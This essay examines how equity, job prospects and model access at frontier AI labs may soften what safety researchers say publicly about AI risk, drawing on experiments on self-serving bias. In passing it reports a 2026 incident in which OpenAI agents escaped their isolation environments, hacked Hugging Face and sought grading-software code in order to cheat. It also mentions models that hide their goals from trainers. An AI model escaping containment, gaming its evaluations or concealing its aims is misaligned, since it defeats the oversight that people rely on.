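# How jobs, equity and model access at frontier AI labs may affect what safety researchers say about risk

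## Frontier labs, safety researchers and what counts as a risk statement

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field works on alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Much of the rest tests models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. Many safety researchers work for frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that train the most capable general AI models. Others hope to work for a lab, own shares in one, have a contract with one or need a lab's permission to run their tests. These ties raise doubts about how far outsiders can rely on what safety researchers say publicly about risk.

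### Who does the research, and who holds the evidence

Outside the labs, a few independent organisations do much of the safety research. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and Apollo Research is a firm that focuses on securing the most advanced systems. Academics also contribute, and some governments run their own institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute. People move between these places. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, used to be a researcher at OpenAI and now heads the AI Futures Project.

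Frontier labs have evidence that outside researchers lack. A lab can study a model long before the public sees it, and it keeps the training records, internal test results and logs of anything that went wrong. This mattered in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision) escaped the environments meant to isolate them and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source software platform. OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood to investigate. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), an NPR story, reports that OpenAI shared limited data and that the investigators called their review "brief". Even so, their findings changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had first indicated that the agents broke in to cheat on a test, but the investigators found that the agents already knew how to cheat and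 that most of them were after the source code of the grading software.

The agents had also compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which Kokotajlo and others considered much more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave few details about that part and involved no outside investigators. Alexander Meinke, head of research at Apollo, complained to NPR that outsiders are "just relying on the AI developers" to investigate properly and report honestly, and said that in recent incidents they have done neither. Apollo works in this field and would gain from wider outside access, so Meinke is not neutral. But he is right that the public has only OpenAI's word about the breach of its own systems.

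Second, the labs have computing power, which many safety experiments need in large amounts. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, most of it for computing. Anthropic is buying that capacity to train and sell models, and only a fraction goes to safety work, but even that fraction would be large compared with the budget of any university or charity.

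A lab can offer its staff a share in the company, which a university, a charity or a civil service cannot. Anthropic has offered equity to administrative staff as well as scientists. VCCircle's *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, which carries a Reuters report, cites a May 2024 job advertisement for a post with duties such as managing calendars and handling expense claims. The post offered a salary of $140,000 to $190,000, plus equity that was to be "a major component of the total compensation".

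### Three kinds of risk statement

From here on, "risk statement" means a public claim about AI danger. It can be a general estimate, a claim about a particular model or incident, or a criticism of a company's conduct. The ties just described affect these three kinds of statement to very different degrees.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a clear example of a general estimate in September 2026. His colleague Jacob Coxon had just resigned with a public warning, and Hubinger backed him, writing that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cited this estimate alongside a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances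 would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but 10 percent when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Oddly, the narrower event got the higher odds, which is a reason for caution about all such estimates.

Some risk statements are about a particular incident. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was on the outside team that examined the Hugging Face attack, compared it with the rogue-agent incidents of six months earlier and wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Other statements only criticize conduct, such as Coxon's verdict on OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs he had worked for: "Neither company is acting responsibly."

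Posts tend to mix these kinds of statement. Alongside his estimate, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and is not clearly on track to get one. He may have meant this as a description of an unsolved scientific problem, but an unfriendly lawyer could read it as criticism of his employer or a report on its internal plans.

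The distinction matters because two kinds of contract restrict different statements. A nondisparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company, even with true or public information. A confidentiality agreement is a promise not to reveal a company's non-public information, whether or not it is critical. A nondisparagement agreement would forbid a sentence like Coxon's, but a confidentiality agreement would not cover it, because it reveals no secret. A claim like Cotra's can describe what OpenAI's agents did without disparaging the company, but anyone who learned of it from confidential transcripts needs OpenAI's consent to make the claim, at least until the company publishes the facts itself. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, could write freely in September about models from several developers hacking their way out of test environments, because by then the incidents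 were public.

Neither contract plainly bars a general estimate, because a researcher can publish a probability without naming an employer or revealing anything confidential. But a confidentiality agreement can prevent the researcher from explaining the estimate. Suppose that test results from an unreleased model raised someone's estimate from 5 percent to 15 percent. That person could publish the new figure but could not describe the results behind it, and an unexplained number is easy to dismiss.

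Jobs and shares could in principle influence anything a researcher says, but a general estimate of AI risk probably does an employer the least harm, because the employers make similar statements themselves. Anthropic, in the prospectus for its share offering, told investors that AI systems pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse them or let them run with a high degree of autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the labs, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Even so, an employee who says that AI might kill everyone is hardly contradicting the firm, whereas one who says that a model now on sale is unsafe, or that management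 is behaving recklessly, gives customers, regulators and investors something to act on. Insiders' frank estimates of the overall risk are therefore weak evidence that they speak freely about everything else.

### Equity, tender offers and model access

Labs pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights that resemble shares. Employees earn this equity over time, a process called vesting. Suppose a company grants a new researcher 48,000 shares over four years, with a one-year vesting cliff (the minimum period of employment before any equity vests). If she leaves after eleven months, she gets no shares. On her first anniversary 12,000 shares vest at once, and another 1,000 vest each month after that. When she leaves, she loses any unvested shares, whatever her reason for going.

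The rights take several forms:

- A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the price on the option is $3 and the share trades at $83, the holder is $80 ahead.
- A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share, which the company delivers once the unit vests.
- A profit participation unit is the form of equity OpenAI gave its staff under its former capped-profit structure, in which investors' returns had a ceiling. It entitled the holder to part of the company's future profits, and these units were at the centre of the departure agreements that came to light in 2024.

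Equity in a private company is hard to cash in because there is no open market for it. Staff usually sell through a tender offer, an organised event in which they may sell some of their shares to buyers the company has approved. The company decides when it happens and who may take part, so a former employee with millions in vested equity may still need the company's goodwill to cash in any of it. A stock-market listing largely removes that dependence, since shareholders can sell to anyone once any initial restrictions expire.

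Third-party evaluators, the outside bodies that test a lab's models or review its risk reports, depend on the labs for model access. Model access is the permission and technical means to test a model, including versions or information not open to the public. It can range from an early login to a version with its safeguards switched off, or the internal records that METR and Redwood saw in part. Nobody outside government can generally compel a lab to grant access, and a lab that dislikes a report can give the evaluator less access next time. This puts pressure mainly on claims about particular models, since making those claims is the evaluators' business.

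### The sums at stake in November 2026

In September, Nolan reported that Anthropic was aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October. The company published its prospectus on 26 October, in *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November at an offer price of $83. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. The widely quoted valuation of $2 trillion held for only part of the day. The shares closed at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion counting employees' options and restricted shares, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Before trading opened the next morning, the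 shares had dropped by as much as another 10 percent, which Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026) attributed to fear that insiders would sell.

OpenAI is still private, so its staff have no public market in which to sell their shares. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* relays a CNBC report of 12 November that the company had raised half the money it first sought, at a valuation below the $1.4 trillion it had pitched but about 47 percent above March's $852 billion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that its stock market listing would wait until 2027, citing safety concerns. Its president, Greg Brockman, has said he expects the company to be ready that year, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

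The Anthropic filing allows a rough estimate of what employees hold. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) counts 1.77 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, plus more than a billion restricted stock units. At the offer price, that comes to about $232 billion, or nearly $44 million for each of some 5,300 employees. The typical current employee has less, because early staff hold far more than recent hires and former employees probably own some of the options. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million each. The research firm Sacra estimates roughly 2,800, but it counts only vested equity, includes people who have left and assumes a slightly lower valuation, so the two figures are closer than they look.

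Someone who resigns stands to lose their unvested equity. According to VCCircle, paper gains on options were $119 billion at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested. Holders could collect the remaining $46 billion or so only by staying, and that figure excludes any restricted stock units. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports that Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. Benson makes his living from such shares and cannot know anyone's motives. People also stay in jobs because they like them or think the work is important.

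Employees also cannot sell all their vested shares at once. Anthropic staff other than the founders could sell 10 percent of their holdings on the first day and may sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results. After that, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, most must commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days before a sale, and many of them at least 60 days before. This is meant to prevent insider trading, but it also means that an employee who decides to say something damaging about the company cannot quickly sell their shares first. Employees who plan to give the money away still have a stake, because a higher share price makes their gift larger. For staff who joined before 17 May 2024, Anthropic adds three shares for every one they pledge to charity, up to half of their vested holding.

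On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a statement reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That commitment concerns how the company trains and releases models, not what its researchers feel able to say about them or what those researchers come to believe while holding the shares.

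A researcher with this much at stake might keep a view private, state a milder one, or gradually and sincerely come to hold a milder one. The labs might also end up employing people who are less worried. But Hubinger and Marks spoke bluntly while their employer was preparing the largest share offering on record, so these ties don't silence or soften every researcher. The question is whether they make the public record understate the danger researchers believe exists, and if so, for which of the three kinds of statement.

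## How a personal stake can lower a stated risk

The argument that these ties make the public record too mild has four premises:

1. Safety researchers have something to lose that a lab controls, such as a job, unvested shares or model access.
2. Alarming statements put it at risk, or researchers think they do.
3. The stake is large enough to change what researchers say or what they believe.
4. The same researchers supply much of the public evidence about AI risk.

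If all four hold, the public record understates the risk that researchers would report if they had nothing at stake. The record might still overstate the true risk if those researchers are far too worried.

### Objections to the premises

Many people in the field have little that a lab can take away, such as a tenured professor with her own funding or a former employee who has sold her shares. Money can even make people bolder, since someone who has already cashed in a few million dollars can afford to resign. The first premise therefore fits a recent hire with mostly unvested equity much better than it fits an early employee. But very few employers can offer the chance to study an unreleased frontier model, and a rich researcher may care more about that than about another year of vesting.

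It is also unclear that researchers take a risk by making alarming statements. Anthropic warns investors of existential risk, and Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 percent while leading a team there. This is a serious problem for the argument when it is applied to general estimates of risk, but less so when it is applied to criticism of an employer. Even for general estimates, it doesn't fully settle the question, because the argument depends on what researchers expect to happen to them. A junior employee may doubt that she could get away with saying what a well-known team leader says.

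The size of a researcher's fortune is a poor guide to how much she would lose by speaking out, so the third premise is less obvious than the sums involved suggest. Suppose she holds $10 million in vested shares and publishes a post so alarming that the share price falls by 0.1 percent. At Anthropic's first closing price, that fall would have cut the company's value by about $1.75 billion, but she would have lost only $10,000. Dismissal is the bigger threat. If she also has $5 million in unvested equity and sees a one-in-ten chance of losing her job over the post, her expected loss is $500,000.

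A researcher who thinks AI may well kill her and her family has a very strong reason to speak. But one more warning probably changes the odds of catastrophe very little, and she alone bears the losses from giving it. She can be sincerely frightened and still conclude that speaking isn't worth it.

As for the fourth premise, anyone can publish a general estimate of risk, so a reader who distrusts insiders can consult other people. Readers have no such alternative for an unreleased model or an internal accident. After the Hugging Face attack, the public relied on OpenAI and investigators it had invited for information. The argument is therefore weakest for general estimates, on which outsiders can speak and insiders often do, and much stronger for claims about particular models. It also assumes that researchers have no equally strong incentive to state a higher risk, although some gain attention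 or funding by sounding alarmed.

### Four routes from 20 percent to 5

Even where the premises hold, a stake can lower the stated risk in different ways. Suppose four researchers at four labs each privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent. A few years later, the figure on the public record at each lab is 5 percent.

Withholding means holding a view and not stating it in public. Ana, for example, never publishes her figure. A colleague who puts the risk at 5 percent publishes his, and readers take it for the whole team's view.

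Softening means stating a milder view than the one you hold. Ben does this when he tells an interviewer the risk is 5 percent but believes it is 20 percent. He could soften without lying by giving his honest figure for human extinction when the interviewer had asked about catastrophes in general, or his figure for the next five years when she meant the century.

Chloe sincerely comes to believe the risk is 5 percent. She spends three years among clever colleagues who have answers to her worries, and she checks alarming papers for mistakes more carefully than reassuring ones. This is motivated belief, which means coming to hold a milder view because it suits one's interests, without intending to mislead. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) called a similar process "moral seduction" and used it to explain why professionals often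 don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

Dev keeps his view but quits, and the lab replaces him with someone who has always believed the risk is 5 percent. This is selection, in which a group's views shift because of a change in who is hired, who stays or who gets access, even though no member changes their mind.

These differences affect which remedies would work. A law that protects employees who speak out could help Ana and might help Ben. It wouldn't help Chloe, who has nothing she wants to say, and it would help with Dev only if he left because he couldn't speak.

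### Telling the routes apart

Three kinds of observation would help separate these cases. Here is what each would ideally turn up:

| Route | Anonymous survey of current staff | Statements after leaving | Private views tracked since before hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Ana answers 20% | Ana says 20%, having said nothing before | Ana stays at 20% |
| Softening | Ben answers 20% | Ben says 20%, having said 5% before | Ben stays at 20% |
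| Motivated belief | Chloe answers 5% | Chloe says 5%, at least at first | Chloe falls from 20% to 5% |
| Selection | Dev's replacement answers 5% | Dev says 20%, as he would have before | Dev stays at 20%, his replacement at 5% |

A simpler test is to compare the risk estimates that lab staff give publicly with those of people who have no stake. Lab staff could give lower estimates in all four cases, so a gap would suggest that at least one of them applies but wouldn't show which.

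Real observations would be less clear-cut than the table. People often leave a job because they have become more worried, so a departing researcher's higher risk estimate may reflect a recent change of mind. Some former employees may still be under contracts that limit what they can say. In a team of eight, an employee may reasonably doubt that any survey is anonymous and give the same cautious answer she would give a journalist.

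Motivated belief is the hardest of the four to establish because it looks so much like learning. An observer couldn't distinguish Chloe from a researcher who joins a lab, sees impressive safety work that outsiders can't see, and lowers their estimate from 20 percent to 5. Telling the two apart would require giving people the same evidence, assigning their interests at random, and seeing whether their conclusions differ. Nobody can do that with careers at AI labs, but psychologists and economists have done it with smaller stakes.

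### The motorcycle lawsuit

In the best-known of these experiments, two players take opposite sides in a mock lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist is suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Both players read the same 27 pages of case material. A judge who read the same pages has set the award at $30,560, but the players don't know this. Each player guesses the award and earns a reward for a close guess. The two then have half an hour to negotiate a settlement, and every five minutes without a deal costs each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees.

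Players are rewarded for accuracy, so they gain nothing by guessing in their own favour. Yet Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that in their earlier experiments the plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice the defendants'. The players had the same facts and differed only in the side they were randomly assigned.

An earlier version of the experiment tested how the bias arises. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, told some players their role before they read the case. Others read the case, guessed the award and named a fair settlement before learning theirs. The economist Autor (2006) explains in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made. As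 this theory predicted, pairs who knew their roles from the start more often failed to settle.

If the same thing happens at AI labs, a researcher who worked out her view of the danger before joining should be harder to sway than one who first thought about it as an employee. But the timing result is fragile. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and found a substantially smaller effect in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. They still call the replication successful, which seems generous. They did find a plausible mechanism: players weighed the legal arguments in a self-serving way, and this accounted for the whole link between knowing their role and failing to settle.

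There is stronger evidence for the basic finding that people's predictions lean towards their own side. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, studied this bias in 468 students from twelve American law schools and found it was stronger in those who dislike ambiguity. They also describe an experiment by other researchers in which first-year law students were randomly assigned to argue one side of a closely balanced appeal. On average, the students came to believe that their side had the better case.

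Warning people about this bias doesn't seem to correct it. Babcock and colleagues found that players who had heard about the bias expected it in their opponents but seemed to think themselves immune. Larger rewards for accuracy may not work either. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study in which students playing prosecutor or defence counsel were no less biased when offered 100 euros for predicting a court's ruling.

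Babcock and colleagues got better results when they asked players to write down the weaknesses in their own case. Among 98 business students, the average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 with this exercise and $21,783 without it, and 4 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent without it. A lab could easily ask its researchers to do something similar before they sign off on a risk assessment, but it might not help much. According to Stark and Milyavsky, other researchers tried the exercise on practising lawyers with real cases and it failed, perhaps because those lawyers had more invested in the outcome. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reads the wider evidence as suggesting that the bias generally persists despite experience and attempts to remove it.

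### Auditors and hired advisers

A safety researcher who assesses her employer's model is more like an auditor than a litigant, because an auditor is supposed to judge a company's accounts impartially while working for that company. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four biggest American accounting firms five accounting problems, chosen because the rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors were asked to imagine that the company itself had hired them, and half that an outside investor had.

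Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for the investor. Years of experience made no difference. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant.

An eight-point gap is modest, but these auditors had reason to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Their client was imaginary, and nobody asked them to justify their decisions to it. A real client that might take its business elsewhere could well have more influence.

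This first experiment can't show whether the auditors believed their answers, but a second came closer to showing this. Moore and colleagues put 112 volunteers into groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent advising each side. After advising their clients, the agents wrote a private valuation of the company that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the $14 million valuation that a panel of experts had chosen.

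An agent who had only been slanting the valuation for the client could have stopped at this point and tried for the bonus. But the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents also had little idea how biased they were. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a third experiment with a similar design, 57 percent of agents bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25 percent of all the agents' valuations were that close. These results seem to fit Chloe's case much better than Ben's.

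Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents in the second experiment. Some got a fixed fee, some got more if their client struck a better deal, and some hoped that the client would reward them with future business. These arrangements did not significantly change the private valuations. Moore and colleagues concluded that being accountable to someone who takes a side appeared to matter more than money.

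If that is right, removing equity from researchers' pay would do less than critics of the labs might hope, because salaried employees without shares would still work for the company. But this is weak evidence that money doesn't matter. Each pay scheme had fewer than 20 agents, and the sums were a few dollars. An experiment like that could easily miss a moderate effect, and it is almost no guide to what several million dollars would do. In a field experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully after several changes, including to who chose and paid them.

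Pay appeared to affect what the agents told their clients. Agents with a fixed fee or a share of the outcome endorsed the client's own valuation about half the time. Those hoping for future business did so only 17 percent of the time, and about two-thirds of the changes they suggested made the client's position more extreme. They seem to have been trying to look useful. Money may therefore mainly affect what people say, by leading them to withhold or soften their views, while loyalty and habit affect what they believe. The samples are too small to be sure.

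### Drug trials and passive smoking

Medicine offers evidence from real careers and money, but without random assignment. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, pooled research that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27 percent more often and favourable conclusions about 34 percent more often. Harms are a closer parallel to AI risk, but the reviewers had only four papers to pool on them and couldn't establish a difference.

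Much of this gap may have nothing to do with what individual scientists believe. A company can test its drug against a weak competitor, fund trials it already expects to succeed or leave disappointing ones unpublished. The reviewers found no sign that company-sponsored trials were worse on the usual measures of quality, and these trials were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often, so some of the favourable tilt came from how people described what they had found.

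The pattern was much stronger in reviews of research on passive smoking. *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The articles' quality, topic, year of publication and peer-review status didn't explain the difference.

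Like the players in the lawsuit experiment, these reviewers were interpreting shared evidence, in this case the scientific literature, but they weren't randomly assigned to the tobacco industry. Tobacco companies had good reason to look for scientists who already doubted the danger and pay them to write. The 29 articles could therefore be the work of people who changed their minds, wrote what they didn't believe, or were picked because they had believed it all along. The study shows that a stake can go with a very large difference in published opinion, but it doesn't show which of these explanations accounts for the difference.

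### From these studies to forecasts of catastrophe

The drug evidence applies best to claims about particular AI models. Like a drug company testing its own drug, a lab testing its own model chooses which tests to run, what to compare the results with and what to publish. Even an honest researcher may then be summarising a set of results that favours the model.

General estimates of catastrophe are more like reviews of passive smoking, since they depend on weighing a large and mixed body of argument. They are also much harder to check. The players in the lawsuit could find out that the judge had awarded $30,560, and the agents' valuations could be compared with the experts' $14 million, but nobody will ever learn what the correct probability of catastrophe was in 2026. The auditors' bias appeared on questions chosen because they lacked a clear answer. The chance of an unprecedented catastrophe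 also lacks one, so estimates of it leave a lot of room for bias.

A personal stake can lower a researcher's stated risk by influencing which comparisons they choose. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, in which each side's view of which other districts were comparable reflected its interests. Someone estimating AI risk also has to choose comparisons. Earlier technologies that frightened people and turned out fine suggest a low figure, while cases in which a more capable species displaced a weaker one suggest a high one. Both comparisons are defensible, so a researcher could favour the comforting one for years without making any identifiable mistake.

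The direction of the bias is less certain. The experiments suggest that people's judgments shift towards the side they work for, but a safety researcher, unlike a plaintiff's lawyer, arguably works for two sides. Her company wants to release its model, and her team's job is to find out what is wrong with it. In a lab where the safety team is strong and respected, the bias could even lead her to overstate the risk.

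The studies also don't show how large the effect would be. Plaintiffs' guesses were nearly double defendants', but that gap doesn't justify doubling every insider's estimate. A twofold bias would be hard to detect, because two groups of researchers could differ that much just by having different questions in mind. In the AI Impacts survey, the typical answer doubled from one question to a narrower one.

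## The hope of a job at a frontier lab

Researchers can depend on a lab before they work for one. Many people in AI safety are students, fellows on training programmes or staff at small nonprofits, and some of them hope to work next at Anthropic or OpenAI. They have no shares in a lab or contract with one, so all they risk by criticising it is a job offer they might never have received.

### How much of the career path leads to a lab

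One of the main ways into the field is MATS, a fellowship in which new researchers work for a few months under an experienced mentor. It had 446 alumni and accepted 4 or 5 percent of applicants when its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, spoke on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community, with Ryan Kidd of MATS*). The summer 2026 round was about as selective, as about 2,200 people applied and roughly 120 got offers, according to MATS's *Where do MATS alumni go?*

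Some MATS mentors work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so a fellow's supervisor may be a colleague of the people who read her next job application. Kidd said applicants need a tangible piece of research and references from people employers trust. In a 2025 MATS survey, 32 alumni credited the program with improving their research skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with providing professional connections and 21 with providing a mentor's reference.

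There is no good figure for how many fellows end up at frontier labs. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that, of 72 early alumni, 49 percent had jobs or internships in alignment or the closely related field of AI control, and 29 percent did alignment research independently. Those figures don't separate a safety job at Anthropic from one at a charity. The 2025 MATS survey gives rates for frontier labs of 50 to 100 percent, depending on the cohort, but these can't be read as placement rates because MATS doesn't define the category, one cohort had four respondents, and successful alumni were more likely to reply. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni of several programmes but doesn't show which programmes' alumni went to which labs.

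There is clearer evidence that the labs are hiring. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year, while FAR AI, a nonprofit, was doubling. MATS considers what labs want when it plans its training. To inform those plans, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed safety teams and found that those at the big labs mainly needed people who can run and refine experiments.

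Career advisers disagree about whether to send people to frontier labs. 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to do good with their careers, lists safety jobs at labs on its job board. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post, objected that the listings made OpenAI and Anthropic look more careful than they had been, and that newcomers deserved a warning. A writer for 80,000 Hours replied below the post that the organization had argued for its position at length, and had also published criticism of OpenAI and a range of expert opinions on working to make AI more capable. The experts gave those opinions anonymously, perhaps because that is normal for career advice, but perhaps also because they didn't want to offend a future employer.

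Pay makes lab jobs more attractive, though probably less than the fortunes of early Anthropic staff suggest. Someone who joins now gets shares at roughly today's price, so they can't expect the gains of people who joined when the company was small. Universities and charities still can't match what a new hire gets. The gap between lab and university pay is harder to measure, because that requires comparing researchers with similar skills and estimating the value of their equity.

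Safety researchers also change employers often. Jan Leike led a safety team at OpenAI and now co-leads alignment science at Anthropic. Richard Ngo had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI's governance team by the time he spoke to 80,000 Hours. Jacob Hilton left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Kidd's interviewer had donated to MATS and advised a fund on grants in the field. These are individual examples, and nobody seems to have counted the moves between labs, evaluators, funders and government institutes. But in a field this small, a researcher who annoys one lab may later meet the same people somewhere else.

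### Caution without a threat

Suppose a 24-year-old fellow drafts a post about a new model, then deletes a sentence calling the company reckless for releasing it before she publishes the rest. She may apply to three or four labs over the next two years, and the sentence would still be online when she did. An employee can at least watch how her manager reacts to criticism, but the fellow has to guess what strangers would mind at companies she has never seen from the inside. If she kept the sentence and a lab turned her down, it probably wouldn't tell her why, so she'd never find out whether the sentence was the reason.

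A researcher who hopes to work at a frontier lab may soften what she says about risk, even though nobody has threatened her and perhaps nobody at any lab would have cared. This caution could make public statements about risk milder even if no lab had ever rejected anyone over one.

Suppose there are five possible hiring managers, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of being put off by the sentence. The chance that at least one is put off is about 41 percent, but she needs only one job, and the chance that all five are put off is one in 100,000. The risks aren't actually independent, because the managers talk to each other and rely on the same references. A strong candidate with several options still has little reason to delete the sentence, and Kidd says there will always be jobs for the best people. Keeping it is riskier for someone who barely meets the bar or wants to join one particular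 team.

People sometimes hold back out of fear rather than calculation. A commenter on *Safety researchers should take public stance* (2025), Bagiński and Buteau's post on the forum LessWrong, recalled "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while at OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, at DeepMind. Looking back, the commenter could often find nothing concrete worth fearing. Applicants know even less than employees about what a lab will tolerate, so the same fear could easily affect them too.

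In at least one documented case, a safety researcher lost a job offer because of public posts. Ngo writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that Resolution, an alignment organisation, offered him a research post and then withdrew it over his publicly expressed political opinions. He had sent his prospective colleagues a politics curriculum he planned to teach, which included topics such as "racial IQ differences", but one of them, Geoffrey Irving, was more concerned about his tweets. According to Ngo, Irving worried that academics new to the field might not want to join, though Ngo didn't get the impression that any particular person had said so. If Ngo is right, Resolution was also acting on a guess about how other people would react.

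This is only Ngo's account, and the organisation isn't a frontier lab. The posts were about race and politics, and many employers would have hesitated over them. The case shows that employers in this field read what candidates have written and sometimes hold it against them, but it doesn't show that a warning about AI would have had the same effect.

Ngo worried that Resolution's plan to automate alignment research would also speed up AI in general. He shared a document about this during the interviews but didn't press the organisation on how it would avoid the problem. After losing the offer, he raised the concern publicly and wrote that he couldn't in good conscience recommend working there. He also admitted that he had failed to consider how incentives were skewing his thinking, although he often writes about that problem. Losing the offer may have made him harsher. Either way, how much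 he criticised the organisation in public depended on whether he still expected to work there.

### Rejection and trust

Fear of rejection should fade once a researcher gets the job or stops wanting it, but the wish to be trusted by people inside the labs can last a whole career. A tenured professor who would never work for OpenAI may still want its researchers to share early results with her, write papers with her and take her warnings seriously.

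Buteau, who co-wrote the LessWrong post, combined several private conversations with friends into one anonymised dialogue. When he asks the friend to say publicly that he would prefer an international agreement to stop the race, the friend first objects that he'd lose face with his colleagues, and only later that he might get fired. Buteau reconstructed the dialogue to support his own argument, so it is weak evidence about how common the worry is, but the order of the objections seems believable.

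Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, gave a less personal version of this worry in the same discussion. He was concerned that senior people would come to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them, not that a lab would fire someone for speaking out. Another LessWrong commenter, aysja, has objected that the word "radical" assumes the risk has been overestimated, since few people would call it radical to stop developing AI if everyone agreed that it was about to kill them.

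Someone who stays quiet for Nanda's reason may have no selfish motive, but the public still doesn't hear her view. A rule that stopped labs from rejecting outspoken applicants wouldn't change her mind, because it couldn't make colleagues trust her.

### When the tone changes after hiring

A researcher might call the labs reckless in 2024, join one in 2026 and then post only about technical results. She may be protecting her position, or she may have seen safety work that reassured her. She may also have applied because she had already become less worried.

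The timing would help to tell these explanations apart. If a researcher softened her tone while her application was pending, she can't have been reassured by anything she saw inside the lab. Comparing what she says about AI risk with what she says about her own lab would also help. If she still gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophe but no longer criticises her own lab, she probably hasn't been reassured about AI in general.

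The best comparison for researchers who join a lab is with similar people who stayed outside, because public events change minds too. Kidd, for example, runs a nonprofit and says he has become more confident that people can get useful work from AI systems before the systems show obvious signs of scheming. If he had joined Anthropic, a critic might have attributed that change to the job.

Labs do hire outspoken pessimists, which counts against the idea that an applicant has to sound relaxed about risk. Kidd associates Hubinger, who now leads a team at Anthropic, with an older theory in which training gives a model goals of its own and the model hides them by producing what its trainers want to see. Several current lab staff also bluntly criticized the race to build superintelligence in replies to the LessWrong post.

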